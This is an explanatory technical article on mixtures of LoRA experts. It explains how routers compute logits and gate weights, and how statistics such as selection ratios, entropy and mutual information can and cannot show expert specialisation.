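# Router logits in mixtures of LoRA experts: what they show about specialisation and whether they explain behaviour

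## How a mixture of LoRA experts routes a token

A mixture of LoRA experts is a frozen language model with small trainable modules, called experts, added to its layers. A router determines, usually for each token separately, which experts are active and how strongly each contributes. The experts use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a fine-tuning method that dates from 2021. The router comes from earlier work on mixture-of-experts models, in which different parts of one network handle different inputs. The router's raw scores, called router logits, are easy to record, and researchers use them to try to learn what each expert does and sometimes why the model gave a particular answer. Whether the logits can support such conclusions depends first on how the model computes and uses them.

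### The layer and its adapters

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token by a vector, a list of some thousands of numbers. This vector passes through a stack of transformer layers, and each layer adds something to it. Li, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *MixLoRA*, write an ordinary layer as two steps:

z = Attention(Norm(h)) + h

h′ = FeedForward(Norm(z)) + z

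A token's hidden state is the vector that represents it at a given layer. The vector h enters the layer and h′ leaves it. Attention brings in information from other tokens in the text, and the feed-forward block then processes each token's vector separately. Norm rescales the numbers to a standard range. Because attention mixes in the context, the same word has different hidden states in different sentences.

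Both blocks consist mostly of large weight matrices: four in attention, and three in the feed-forward block of a Llama model. Ordinary fine-tuning changes every number in them. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, freeze each matrix W and train a correction beside it:

y = Wx + BAx

Here x is the input to the matrix, A is a thin matrix that reduces x to r numbers, and B is a thin matrix that expands those numbers to full width. The number r is called the rank. If W is 4,096 by 4,096 and r is 16, the frozen matrix W holds about 16.8 million numbers, while A and B together hold about 131,000. Training starts with random values in A and zeros in B, so the adapter initially adds nothing. Most implementations also multiply BAx by a constant α/r, which the formulas below leave out. For GPT-3, adapting only the query and value matrices of attention at rank 4 cut the file saved for each task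 from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. After training, one can add BA to W, so that the adapted model runs exactly as fast as the original.

A single adapter has to serve all the data at once, and different kinds of data can pull it in different directions. Chen, Jie and Ma (2024), in *LLaVA-MoLE*, fine-tuned a model that answers questions about images. When they added document and biomedical examples to a general training set, the score on a general benchmark fell from 306.3 to 295.8. Their remedy, like that of many others, was to attach several adapters to the same layer and let a router choose among them. He, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants*, give the general form of such designs, which in the notation used here is:

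y = Wx + Σ gᵢBᵢAᵢx

Each pair BᵢAᵢ is one LoRA expert, and gᵢ is its gate weight. Because the gate weights depend on x, each token in effect gets its own weight matrix, so merging the adapters into W no longer works.

### One token, step by step

Suppose a token reaches a layer with four LoRA experts, of which the router may use two (k = 2). The router is a matrix with one row per expert. It takes the dot product of each row with the token's hidden state, which gives one number per expert, the router logit. The logit is high when the hidden state points in the same direction as the expert's row. This takes very little computation, since a router for eight experts and a hidden state of 4,096 numbers has only 32,768 weights.

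Say the logits come out as 2, 1, 0 and −1. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing by the total:

pᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σ exp(sⱼ)

| Expert | Logit | exp(logit) | Probability | Gate weight after top-2 and renormalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 7.389 | 0.644 | 0.731 |
| 2 | 1 | 2.718 | 0.237 | 0.269 |
| 3 | 0 | 1.000 | 0.087 | 0 |
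| 4 | −1 | 0.368 | 0.032 | 0 |

Top-k selection keeps the two experts with the highest probabilities, and the model never computes the outputs of the others. Their two probabilities add up to 0.881, so the model renormalises them, dividing each by 0.881 to make them sum to one. The layer's output is then Wx + 0.731·B₁A₁x + 0.269·B₂A₂x. At the next adapted layer, another router with its own weights repeats the procedure on the updated hidden state.

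Adding the same constant c to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, because it multiplies each exponential and their total by the same factor, exp(c), which cancels. Logits of 102, 101, 100 and 99 give the same probabilities as the row above. A raw logit is therefore neither high nor low in itself, and comparing the raw logits of two layers is meaningless. Only the gaps between logits affect the probabilities. A gap of 1 makes one expert's probability 2.718 times another's, whatever the remaining experts score. Multiplying the logits changes the gaps, and so the probabilities. Doubling the logits to 4, 2, 0 and −2 leaves the same two experts selected but raises the first probability from 0.644 to 0.865.

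Designs differ in the last steps, so logs of "gate weights" from different codebases may hold different quantities. *MoLora* (Shah and Wagle, 2026) picks the k highest logits first and applies softmax only to those. This gives 0.731 and 0.269 again, because the ratio between two exponentials does not depend on the others. Li and colleagues' published formula has no renormalisation, which would leave 0.644 and 0.237. Each of their experts also includes the frozen feed-forward block, so weights that sum to 0.881 would shrink that block's contribution by 12 per cent. Chen and colleagues take the single highest-scoring expert and add its output without a gate weight.

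A gate weight also does not measure how much an expert changes the output. That depends on the whole product gᵢBᵢAᵢx, and the router computes its logits before any expert has run. If the second expert's output in the example were five times as long as the first's, the second expert would contribute almost twice as much despite its lower weight. *Score the Update, Not the Token* (2026) identifies this as a weakness of nearly all LoRA-expert routers and proposes a design, VANE, that scores each expert's update. A small trained component predicts which direction the token's output should move to reduce the model's error, and the router ranks candidate updates by how well they align with that direction. VANE beat the best of twelve baselines by roughly one point on two sets of tasks, and its scores tracked the measured usefulness of experts far more closely than those of routers that use only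 the token. A high logit from an ordinary router is therefore a prediction from the hidden state, and it may be a poor one.

### Full-size experts and the load-balancing loss

LoRA mixtures inherited their router from models with full-size experts, and much of the evidence about what routing does comes from those models. In *Switch Transformers* (2021), Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer replaced feed-forward blocks with sets of complete feed-forward networks, trained them with the rest of the model from the start, and sent each token to one network. Openly released language models such as Mixtral, OLMoE and gpt-oss also have full-size experts. Routing has a larger effect in these models because the chosen experts supply everything the routed part of the block adds to a token, whereas in a LoRA mixture the frozen block always runs and the router's choice affects only a low-rank correction. In the Switch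 design, the logged routing decision can also differ from the computation that took place. Each expert accepts a limited number of tokens per batch, and the surplus, typically under 1 per cent, skips the block even though the router assigned it to an expert. Chen and colleagues raised this limit in their LoRA mixture so that no token was dropped.

Left alone, a router may settle on a few favourites and starve the rest. The usual remedy is a load-balancing loss, a penalty added to the training objective. Fedus and colleagues define it as:

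L = α · N · Σ fᵢPᵢ

N is the number of experts, fᵢ is the fraction of the batch's tokens sent to expert i, and Pᵢ is the average probability the router gives expert i over the same batch. Switch Transformers sets the coefficient α to 0.01. With four experts used equally, every fᵢ and Pᵢ is ¼ and N·Σ fᵢPᵢ equals 1. If every token in the batch had the logits of the worked example and went to its top expert, the value would be 4 × 0.644, or about 2.58. Since fᵢ is based on a count, the training signal flows only through Pᵢ and lowers the probabilities of over-used experts. In the top-k version by He and colleagues, fᵢ counts every token that has expert i among its top k, so the balanced value is k.

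The loss rewards even use of the experts over a batch, whether or not they specialise. A router that sends a quarter of the tokens to each expert with full certainty scores 1, and so does a router that gives every expert a probability of ¼ for every token. Even use is therefore not evidence for or against a division of labour. The loss can also break up a division that would otherwise form. If 60 per cent of a batch is mathematics and one expert takes all of it, while the other three share the rest equally, the score is about 1.65, and training pushes some of the mathematics to the other experts. The strength of that push depends on α. Li and colleagues compared several values of α on three question-answering datasets and got the best average accuracy at 0.001, with lower accuracy at higher values and with no balancing.

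The load-balancing loss may have a larger role than intended in Chen and colleagues' method. A router learns from the main task only if its output multiplies something in the forward computation, and Fedus and colleagues point out that the gate value serves this purpose. Chen and colleagues' printed equations contain no such factor. Taken literally, they mean that only the load-balancing loss trains the router, so nothing would make its logits reflect which expert suits a token. Renormalising after top-1 selection would have the same result, because the single remaining weight is then always 1.

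### Design choices behind a routing log

Two further designs from 2024 differ more from the standard router. *Mixture of LoRA Experts* (MoLE; Wu, Huang and Wei, 2024) combines already trained adapters for text and image models. *Mixture-of-LoRAs* (Feng, Hao and colleagues, 2024) assigns whole texts to domain-specific adapters.

| Design | What the router reads | One decision per | Experts that act |
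|---|---|---|---|
| MoLE (Wu and colleagues) | outputs of all the LoRAs | sequence | all, weighted |
| Mixture-of-LoRAs (Feng and colleagues) | the sequence, with domain labels in training | sequence | one |
| MixLoRA (Li and colleagues) | hidden state | token | two of eight |
| LLaVA-MoLE (Chen and colleagues) | hidden state | token | one |
| MoLoRA (Shah and Wagle) | hidden state | token | top k |

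With soft mixing, as in MoLE, every expert contributes to every output, so the log consists of continuous weights. With top-k routing, the log shows a clear choice, partly because it leaves out how close the scores were. Unless the researcher also saves the logits, an expert that narrowly missed selection looks the same as one that scored far lower. The number of active experts can also vary. AdaMoLE, a variant that He and colleagues review, activates every expert whose score passes a threshold computed from the input, so one token may use more experts than the next.

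The number of routers, a choice made for performance, determines how many decisions there are to log for each token. In a model of 32 layers with seven adapted matrices each, there are 224 decisions per token with a router for each matrix, 32 with a router for each layer, and one with a single router for the whole model. Chen and colleagues let the matrices of one feed-forward block share a router, so a token sent to expert 2 uses expert 2 in all of them. Wu and colleagues compared the options in image generation, scoring how well the images matched their text prompts. A router per transformer block scored 0.766, a router per layer 0.760, a router per matrix 0.731, and a single router 0.722. Wu and colleagues suspect that control at the level of single matrices disturbs relations among the parts of a trained adapter.

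Token-level routing can send neighbouring words to different experts, so researchers can test whether an expert receives mostly digits, say, or punctuation. They cannot test this with sequence-level routing, because all tokens of a text share one assignment. MoLE's gate is sequence-level, although it sits inside the layers. It flattens the LoRAs' outputs for the entire sequence into one long vector and computes a single set of weights from it. Feng and colleagues' model has a router in each layer, and at inference it selects one expert by a vote or by the last router's choice. Some token-level routers do not use learned scores. For models whose vocabulary reserves separate ranges for text and image tokens, Shah and Wagle also describe a router that looks up the token's number. They use a learned router where the number does not show which expert to use, as with the word "function", which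 has the same number in a program as in an essay.

The placement of the adapters determines how much of the fine-tuning passes through a router. Li and colleagues put their experts in the feed-forward blocks and an ordinary single LoRA in attention, as do Chen and colleagues. The attention adapters act on every token without a router. Fine-tuning may have changed the model's behaviour through them, and even a complete record of the routing would reflect this only indirectly, through the hidden states that reach later routers. Feng and colleagues place experts beside the attention matrices as well.

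The word "expert" also refers to different things in different designs. In HydraLoRA, another design that He and colleagues describe, all experts share one matrix A and differ only in B, so they start from the same compressed version of the input. MoLA gives different layers different numbers of experts. An expert chosen for a quarter of the tokens gets an even share in a layer with four experts, but twice an even share in a layer with eight. Comparisons of selection ratios (the shares of tokens that go to each expert) across layers therefore need to account for the number of experts in each layer.

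### Where an expert gets its identity

A statement such as "expert 3 does mathematics" can rest on very different foundations, depending on how the experts came about.

In MoLE and MoLoRA, each adapter is trained separately, before the router. For MoLE, Wu and colleagues take LoRAs trained on, for instance, different language tasks or visual subjects, freeze them and the base model, and train only the gates. For MoLoRA, Shah and Wagle train four rank-32 adapters for different kinds of reasoning, then a small two-layer router that chooses among them for each token. With these adapters, the 1.7-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, an open language model, outscored the 8-billion-parameter version on four reasoning benchmarks by 2 to 14 per cent. The name "maths adapter" accurately describes what such an adapter was trained on, but it doesn't show that the adapter does something for mathematics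 that the others do not, or that the router selects it for mathematical tokens.

MixLoRA and LLaVA-MoLE have no named experts. MixLoRA (Li and colleagues) trains eight adapters of rank 16 together with their router on a mixture of tasks. LLaVA-MoLE (Chen and colleagues) also trains its experts and router together, on image-and-text data. It used three experts for a mixture of three datasets, but nothing in the training assigned one expert to each dataset. The numbering of the experts is arbitrary, since swapping experts 3 and 5 along with the matching rows of the router doesn't change what the model computes. "Expert 3" in one training run therefore doesn't correspond to expert 3 in the next run, or even at the next layer of the same model. Researchers can name these experts only by looking at the routing after training, so routing logs matter most as evidence in models of this kind.

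Feng and colleagues first train one adapter for each of eight domains, including finance, medicine and programming problems. They then train the routers and adapters together on the usual language-modelling objective plus a classification loss, which penalises a router when it fails to pick the adapter that matches the text's domain label. The routers learned these labels almost perfectly. If a log from this model shows that the router picked the finance adapter for financial text, that confirms that the classifier works. It isn't evidence that the model developed this specialisation on its own, because the designers matched adapters to domains before training the routers.

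## How router logits become selection ratios

Researchers usually name the experts of a jointly trained mixture by their selection ratios at a given layer. A typical finding is that expert 3 receives 40 per cent of the maths tokens. This figure depends on which tokens the researcher counted and how, and it means little without the same expert's selection ratio on other text.

### From labelled text to a table of counts

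The calculation starts with texts labelled by category, such as "maths" or "code". *Let's Scale Step by Step* (2026), which analyses a model with full-size experts, uses up to 200 prompts from each of several benchmarks in English, other languages, mathematics and code. It adds a reference solution after each coding prompt because the prompt may be mostly English and the log needs to contain actual code. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Let the Expert Stick to His Last*, also studied a model with full-size experts and found that 32 blocks of 4,096 tokens were enough to identify the experts most relevant to a task.

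The model then processes the texts while a few lines of added code save the logits at every router. With 32 routers and eight experts each, the code saves 256 numbers per token, or about 67 megabytes for a sample of that size at two bytes per number. Hayashi, Mukunoki and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-wise MoE Routing Locality under Shared-Prefix Code Generation*, saved only the indices of the selected experts, using an option in their serving software. This is enough to compute selection ratios, but not statistics that use gate weights.

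Selection ratios need to exclude padding. Software processes texts in batches and fills up the shorter ones with a padding token, which the routers may score like any other. If the texts of one task fill 60 of 100 positions and those of another fill 95, padding makes up 40 per cent of the first task's log and 5 per cent of the second's. Whichever expert receives the padding will then appear to prefer the task with shorter texts. *Routing in Gradient Space* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2026), which trained LoRA experts on frozen DeBERTa and Qwen3 models, counts only non-padding tokens.

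Prompt tokens and generated tokens also belong in separate tables. *Router Prior Bias* (2026) separates question tokens from answer tokens for two models with full-size experts. Models from two training runs receive the same benchmark prompts but write different answers, so a difference in their routing on those answers may reflect only the different wording. Giving both models the same fixed text removes this problem.

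Each router has one table of counts for the remaining data, with a row for each category and a column for each expert. Each token adds one to the count for each of its k selected experts. If the router selects experts once per sequence, each text adds its counts only once, regardless of length.

### Ratios and mean gate weights

The selection ratio of expert i for category c at one router is:

rᵢ(c) = (tokens of c for which the router selects i) / (tokens of c)

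The router selects k experts for every token, so the ratios for a category add up to k. If all n experts are used equally, each ratio is k/n. Muennighoff and colleagues (2024) call this quantity "domain specialisation" in *OLMoE*. The name overstates what it measures, since an expert selected for every token in every domain would score 100 per cent on all of them.

Wang and colleagues divide the ratio by k so that the ratios for all experts add up to 1. The chance level, which is the ratio each expert would have under even use, depends on whether a paper does this. For Mixtral, which selects two of eight full-size experts, *Mixtral of Experts* (Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2024) gives a chance level of 12.5 per cent, while *OLMoE* gives 25 per cent. Comparing a ratio from *OLMoE* with the 12.5 per cent level would make an evenly used expert look like a specialist.

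Wang and colleagues also average within each text before averaging across texts. If an expert is selected for half the tokens in a 100-token text and a tenth of those in a 900-token text, its ratio is 14 per cent over all tokens but 30 per cent as an average over texts. Both figures are legitimate, but the token average mostly describes long texts, while the text average gives a short, unusual text as much influence as any other.

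A selection ratio discards the gate weights. The mean gate weight keeps them:

mean gᵢ(c) = (sum of gᵢ over the tokens of c) / (tokens of c)

An expert that came second for every token, as expert 2 did in the earlier worked example, would have a selection ratio of 100 per cent but a mean gate weight of only 0.269. The mean doesn't show how often an expert is selected, because an expert with a weight of 0.2 on every token has the same mean as one with a weight of 1 on a fifth of them. *MoE²-LoRA* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026), which adds LoRA experts to models that already have full-size ones, uses selection counts because these match the experts that the model runs. Averaging the raw logits is of little use, since only the differences between them matter.

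### One token or the whole dataset

Two further statistics describe how concentrated the router's weights are for a single token. Entropy is computed from the probabilities before selection:

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

The entropy of the router's probabilities is 0 when one expert has all the probability, and log n when all n experts have equal probabilities. It is measured in bits with base-2 logarithms and in nats with natural logarithms, and one nat equals 1.44 bits. The probabilities in the earlier example (0.644, 0.237, 0.087 and 0.032) have an entropy of 1.37 bits, out of a maximum of 2.

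Effective support size is the number of experts that carry appreciable weight for the token. Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *ReMix*, apply it to mixtures of LoRA experts:

ESS = (Σ gᵢ)² / Σ gᵢ²

If m experts share the weight equally, ESS is m. Gate weights of 0.731 and 0.269 give 1.65, because the layer runs two experts but gives one of them most of the weight. Renormalising the weights doesn't change ESS, since it multiplies the numerator and denominator by the same factor. Under top-1 routing ESS is always 1, so researchers who want to know how strongly the router favoured one expert have to compute it from the probabilities before selection, which gives 2.09 in the example. Neither entropy nor ESS shows which experts received the weight.

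The effective expert count describes a whole set of tokens. *Mixture of Wide Experts* (2026) computes it from fᵢ, the share of all selections that go to expert i, which is the selection ratio divided by k:

N = exp(−Σ fᵢ log fᵢ)

When the formula uses natural logarithms, N is 1 if one expert gets every selection and n if all n experts get equally many. Hayashi and colleagues use 2 in place of e and base-2 logarithms, which gives the same N. N does not reflect the gate weights or which tokens went to which experts.

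Confusing the two levels leads to opposite conclusions about the same router. Suppose each token puts all its weight on one of four experts, and each expert receives a quarter of the tokens. The effective support size is then 1 for every token, while the effective expert count is 4. All four experts are in full use, on different tokens, but a researcher who looked only at the support size might report that the router had collapsed and wasted three of them. If every token went to expert 1 instead, the support size would still be 1, but the expert count would fall to 1. Qiu and colleagues found support sizes near 1 in a trained LoRA mixture and note that the dominant LoRA can differ from one input to the next.

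This mistake is easy to make because different measures can have similar names. *Routing Collapse in Multimodal Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) also reports a mean "effective expert count", but it computes the count for each sample and then averages the results. In the four-expert example, that method gives 1, while the formula above gives 4.

For token-level routers, Li, Du and colleagues average the probabilities over all tokens of a text, then take the entropy of the result. If the router sends equal numbers of tokens to each of four experts, each token with probability 1, the text has an entropy of 2 bits by this method, although the entropy of every token is 0. High "routing entropy" in a published table can therefore mean either that the router spreads each token's probability over several experts or that it sends different tokens to different experts with high probability.

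### Mutual information between task and expert

None of these statistics compares categories. Mutual information does, and it reduces the whole table of counts to one number. Write q(c,i) for the share of all counts that fall in category c and expert i, and q(c) and q(i) for the totals of the row and the column:

I = Σ q(c,i) log₂ [ q(c,i) / (q(c) q(i)) ]

The sum runs over all cells with at least one count. Each term compares a cell's observed share with the share expected if category and expert were independent. The result is how much knowing the selected expert reduces uncertainty about the category, measured in bits.

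Take two tasks of 1,000 tokens each, four experts and top-1 routing, and consider three ways in which the router might send the tokens:

| Routing | Task one, experts 1 to 4 | Task two, experts 1 to 4 | Overall use | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 250, 250, 250, 250 | 250, 250, 250, 250 | 25% each | 0 |
| Split by task | 500, 500, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 500, 500 | 25% each | 1 bit |
| Digits to expert 1 | 400, 200, 200, 200 | 100, 300, 300, 300 | 25% each | 0.091 bits |

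With even routing, every cell holds an eighth of the 2,000 counts, which is the product of its task's share (½) and its expert's share (¼), so every logarithm is log₂ 1, or 0. When the tasks split the experts between them, the four occupied cells each hold a quarter of the counts, twice the expected eighth. Each contributes ¼ × log₂ 2, and the total is 1 bit. That is the maximum for two equally large tasks, because the task can be determined from the expert's number. In all three rows, each expert's overall use is 25 per cent and the effective expert count is 4, so no measure of balance can distinguish the rows.

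The maximum depends on the sizes of the categories. If task one had 9,000 tokens and task two 1,000, the same complete split would score only 0.47 bits. *Let's Scale Step by Step* avoids this by giving every domain equal weight, however many tokens it has, and dividing the result by the logarithm of the number of domains. A score of 0.15 then means that routing removes 15 per cent of the uncertainty about the domain, not that one could guess the domain correctly 15 per cent of the time. Li, Du and colleagues divide instead by the average of the task and expert entropies, so their scores can't be compared directly with these. For the complete split in the table, the two entropies are 1 and 2 bits, which gives a score of 0.67, where the other method gives 1.

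Published values are often far below the maximum. *Elastic MoE* (2025) measured mutual information between expert use and three domains (maths, common sense and code) and reports 0.047 for standard top-k routing and 0.063 for the best variant. The maximum for three equally weighted domains is 1.10 nats or 1.58 bits, so in either unit both values are below 6 per cent of it, and the increase of a third between them is small relative to the maximum.

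Mutual information does not show which category or which expert produced the association. A score of 0.1 may come from one unusual domain or from small differences among all domains, and only the table shows which. *Let's Scale Step by Step* therefore also plots how far each domain's distribution over experts differs from the average of all domains.

Some measures called specialisation compare expert use within a category to uniform use rather than to use in other categories. *DBES* (2026), a set of metrics for models with full-size experts, measures how far expert use within a domain departs from uniform. If a router sent every token of both tasks to expert 1, this measure would reach its maximum, which is 2 bits with four experts, while the mutual information would be 0. A high score therefore shows that expert use is concentrated within a domain, but the router may favour the same experts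 in every domain.

### When a token type looks like a task

In the last row of the table, expert 1 receives all the digits and no other tokens. Digits make up 40 per cent of task one and 10 per cent of task two, and the other three experts share the remaining tokens equally in both tasks. Expert 1 therefore takes four times as large a share of task one as of task two, and 80 per cent of its tokens come from task one. From these task figures alone, it would seem fair to say that expert 1 specialises in task one.

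Each task's tokens can be split into digits and other tokens. The router in this example sends every digit to expert 1, whichever task it comes from, and every other token has an equal chance of going to experts 2, 3 and 4. Within each token type, the mutual information between task and expert is 0, so the router doesn't respond to the task itself. The tasks have different selection ratios only because they contain different proportions of digits.

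The 0.091 bits in the table equal 0.063 nats, about the size of the highest value in *Elastic MoE*. A modest difference in vocabulary could therefore produce a similar value, though this doesn't show that token types produced the published one. Real domains differ in far more than how often digits appear. *OLMoE* describes domain and vocabulary specialisation as closely linked for this reason, and its example is a full-size expert that is selected often for family words such as "brother" and is also among the most used experts on books.

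Researchers have controlled for this in several ways. *MoE Routing Testbed* (2026), which studies small models, measures the extent to which each expert's tokens come from a single domain, excluding tokens that are not specific to any domain. Hayashi and colleagues compared positions in different programs that a model with 256 full-size experts had written in response to the same prompt. They measured overlap as the number of experts two positions shared, divided by the total number of distinct experts used at the two positions. Overlap averaged 0.483 when both positions held the same token and 0.175 when the tokens differed, compared with 0.016 for random selection. Token identity accounts for much of the overlap in this comparison, but other things the programs share also contribute.

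Shah and Wagle tested whether a router for LoRA experts can separate domains without relying on token identity. They trained the router on artificial embeddings for code, maths and prose that all used the same range of token IDs, and it sent each domain to its own adapter every time. This shows that a router can separate domains by context alone. It is weaker evidence about real text, because the embeddings had separate active dimensions for each domain, which made the domains easy to tell apart.

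### What to compare a ratio with

The chance level k/n is the simplest baseline, but it is a poor one when the router selects an expert often on all kinds of text. In Hayashi and colleagues' experiment, one expert at layer 14 was among the eight selected for 67 per cent of token positions, whereas even use would give 3 per cent. All 851 programs answered the same request for a sorting function in C, so we cannot tell from this figure whether the router selects that expert for code, for sorting or for text in general. A better baseline would be the same expert's selection ratio on other text.

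Even with a second category, some difference will appear by chance. Mutual information is never negative, so random fluctuations in the counts always push it up. For N independent tokens, C categories and n experts, with no real association between category and expert, its expected value is roughly (C − 1)(n − 1)/2N nats. With 2,000 tokens, this is less than 0.001 for two tasks and four experts, but 0.11 for eight domains and 64 experts, which is nearly twice the highest value in *Elastic MoE*.

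Shuffling the labels estimates this noise directly. The researcher randomly reassigns the category labels, recomputes the statistic, repeats this perhaps a thousand times, and checks whether the real value stands out from the shuffled ones. The labels should be shuffled between whole texts rather than single tokens, because neighbouring tokens are far from independent. *A Spatio-Temporal Expert Prefetching Framework for Efficient MoE-based LLM Inference* (2026) found that consecutive tokens in models with full-size experts share nearly twice as many experts as independent random selection would predict. Two thousand tokens from ten texts are therefore much weaker evidence than 2,000 independent tokens would be, and shuffling token by token underestimates the noise.

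*ELDR* (2026) correlates a request's use of each full-size expert while the model reads the prompt with its use of each while the model writes the answer. As a control, it pairs prompts at random with the answers to other requests, and the mean correlation is still 0.18. A correlation of 0.2 between a prompt and its own answer would therefore not be evidence that routing is specific to that request.

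Shuffling the labels doesn't control for token types. In the digit example, shuffling would reduce the mutual information to nearly 0, so the real value of 0.091 bits would stand out and the researcher would conclude that expert 1 prefers task one. The test correctly rules out luck, but the digits can still entirely explain a real association between task and expert. To rule that out, the researcher has to compare the tasks within each token type.

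An untrained router can be used to estimate how much of the selection pattern arises without router training. Hidden states for maths and prose already differ in the frozen model, so a router with random weights will probably send them to different experts to some extent. The easiest way to measure this is to save the hidden states from the trained model and score them with a random router. Any further separation by the trained router is more likely to be learned.

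Random routers can also produce concentrated weights, as Qiu and colleagues prove for routers whose parameters are drawn from a normal distribution. In their example, with eight LoRAs and a hidden state of 1,024 random entries of 1 or −1, there is at least an 84 per cent probability that at most two LoRAs have a relatively large weight. The example assumes a standard deviation of 1 for the router's parameters, which gives the logits a standard deviation of 32. Under Kaiming initialisation, a common scheme, the logits' standard deviation would be about 1.4, and the weights would be much less concentrated. If the router has no bias term, the scale of the parameters doesn't affect which experts top-k selects, so a random router of any scale can serve as a baseline for selection ratios. A baseline for entropy or support size must use the scale at which training began.

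Repeating training with different random seeds shows whether a pattern comes from the method or from one run. *Cosine-Similarity Routing with Semantic Anchors for Interpretable Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (2025) compared how distinct the experts' tokens were under two kinds of router. Over three seeds, the scores were 0.808 ± 0.001 and 0.805 ± 0.004, so a single run of each could have shown either router ahead. Li, Du and colleagues average over five seeds. Yang and colleagues trained each configuration once because of the cost, so the detailed pattern of layers and experts they describe may be partly specific to that run.

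### Expert numbers, near-ties and averages

Expert numbers are arbitrary, so averaging selection ratios over seeds can hide specialisation. Suppose task one uses experts 1 and 2 in one run and experts 3 and 4 in the next. Both runs have a mutual information of 1 bit. If the researcher averages each numbered expert's selection ratios over the two runs, every ratio becomes 25 per cent and the difference between the tasks disappears. Computing the mutual information or the effective expert count within each run, then averaging the results, avoids this problem. Averaging the ratios themselves requires first matching the experts between runs, for instance by the tokens they receive.

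The same applies to averaging over layers, except in Yang and colleagues' model, where all layers share one pool of LoRA experts. An expert number in that model therefore refers to the same adapter in every layer, but not in another training run.

When two logits are nearly tied, a small difference can decide which expert the router selects for a token. Suppose the logits for four experts are 2, 1.01, 1.00 and −1, and the router selects the top two. Expert 3 narrowly misses selection. *Evidence for Shared Routing Geometry and Dynamics in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) defines the routing margin as the gap between the lowest selected logit and the highest rejected one, and proves that the selection stays the same if every logit changes by less than half the margin. Here the margin is 0.01, so lowering expert 2's logit by 0.005 and raising expert 3's by the same amount could swap them.

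Such changes happen even when the model is unchanged, because training and serving software may round the same calculation slightly differently. *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (2025) ran a model with full-size experts in both and found that about 10 per cent of routers picked different experts. For 94 per cent of tokens, the choice differed in at least one layer. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a similar result for a mixture with 24 routed layers and four experts per token, where only 8.0 per cent of positions had the same selection at every layer. Selection ratios over many tokens probably change less, since swaps in opposite directions partly cancel. A claim about one token's exact routing path (its sequence of experts from layer to layer) needs to be supported by the margins and a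 log from the same software that produced the answer.

Averages over layers and tokens can hide structure even when every count is correct. If only two of 32 layers separate maths from code, the average mutual information will be close to 0, as it will be if every layer separates them slightly. In Hayashi and colleagues' data, the overlap of experts between different programs fell for identical tokens, from 0.71 at the first layer to 0.49 at layer 14, but rose for different tokens, from 0.10 to 0.22. Most pairs of positions hold different tokens, so the average over all pairs is close to the figure for different tokens and hides the fall for identical ones.

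## Selection by task and by layer

Trained LoRA mixtures can also use their experts evenly overall while favouring different experts for different tasks. Li, Song and colleagues (2025) report this in *LoRA-Mixer* for six LoRA experts of rank 64, attached to the attention matrices of Llama 3 8B and to projection matrices in two other base models. They first trained the experts on separate tasks, then trained the router on 2,000 mixed examples with a penalty that kept the experts close to their earlier weights. The router selects three experts per token.

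Across 1,000 examples sampled evenly from seven benchmarks in medicine, grammar, sentiment, mathematics, science and code, each expert received between 15 and 18 per cent of the selections; even use would give 16.7 per cent. On medical questions, maths word problems and coding problems taken separately, the router gave more weight to the relevant experts. A router trained with the ordinary load-balancing loss alone spread the weight about evenly on all three.

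### A loss for concentrated routing

Li, Song and colleagues attribute this difference to their routing specialisation loss:

L = α Σ p̄ᵢf̄ᵢ − λ · mean H(p)

The first term is a load-balancing loss, in which p̄ᵢ is the average probability of expert i and f̄ᵢ is its share of the selections. H(p) is the entropy of the router's probabilities for one token. Load balancing alone doesn't distinguish a router that gives all six experts equal probability for every token from one that sends each of six equally common tasks to its own expert. The first router has an entropy of 2.58 bits and the second has an entropy of 0, so penalising entropy would favour the second.

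Minimising L as printed would raise the entropy, because the entropy term has a minus sign. The paper's text describes a loss that lowers entropy, and the measurements match that description. When Li, Song and colleagues raised α and λ together in two steps, the entropy fell from 1.9 to 1.5 and then to 1.2, so their code probably uses the opposite sign. Because both coefficients changed each time, these runs can't show how much of the fall came from the entropy term. The values must be in bits, because the maximum entropy for six experts is 1.79 nats. The best-performing setting had an entropy of 1.5 bits, equivalent to about 2.8 equally weighted experts, so it was far from using one expert per token.

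The paper also argues mathematically that load balancing prevents specialisation. It replaces the load-balancing loss with Σ p̄ᵢ² and shows that this sum is smallest when every p̄ᵢ is 1/6. The proof is correct, but it concerns averages over the whole dataset, and a router that sends each of six equally common tasks to its own expert also has averages of 1/6. Batch size may better explain the even spread within each task. Li, Song and colleagues trained the experts on one example at a time. If they trained the router this way too and computed the loss on each example, every batch contained a single task, and the loss penalised any preference for some experts over others within that task.

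Sharper routing by task improved accuracy mainly when the router had little training data. With 2,000 examples, the average over seven benchmarks was 79.26 with the specialisation loss and 77.29 with load balancing alone. From 4,000 to 10,000 examples the gap stayed below half a point, and at 4,000 load balancing alone was slightly ahead.

### Task labels in the router's loss

The specialisation loss rewards concentration without specifying which expert should receive a task, whereas the classification loss in Mixture-of-LoRAs specifies the correct adapter for every text. Feng and colleagues report that, with eight domain adapters on Qwen-7B, the router picked the matching adapter for 99.90 per cent of about 15,000 test texts. A separate text classifier trained on the same data reached 99.67 per cent. The eight datasets have distinctive formats and include both English and Chinese, so it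 is easy to recognise which one a text comes from. The last router's choice was more stable than a vote among all the routers.

They then removed the classification loss and let the model route each token separately. Test perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose from 3.80 to 3.86. A version without labels that started from random adapters also scored 3.80, so good predictions by this measure did not require labels. The labels did affect the individual adapters, whose average perplexity on their own domains went from 4.01 before joint training to 3.80 with the classification loss and 4.04 without it. Without labels, the router may have trained each adapter partly on text from other domains, which could explain the higher figure. Selection ratios for that version would show whether this happened, but Feng and colleagues compare the versions only on performance.

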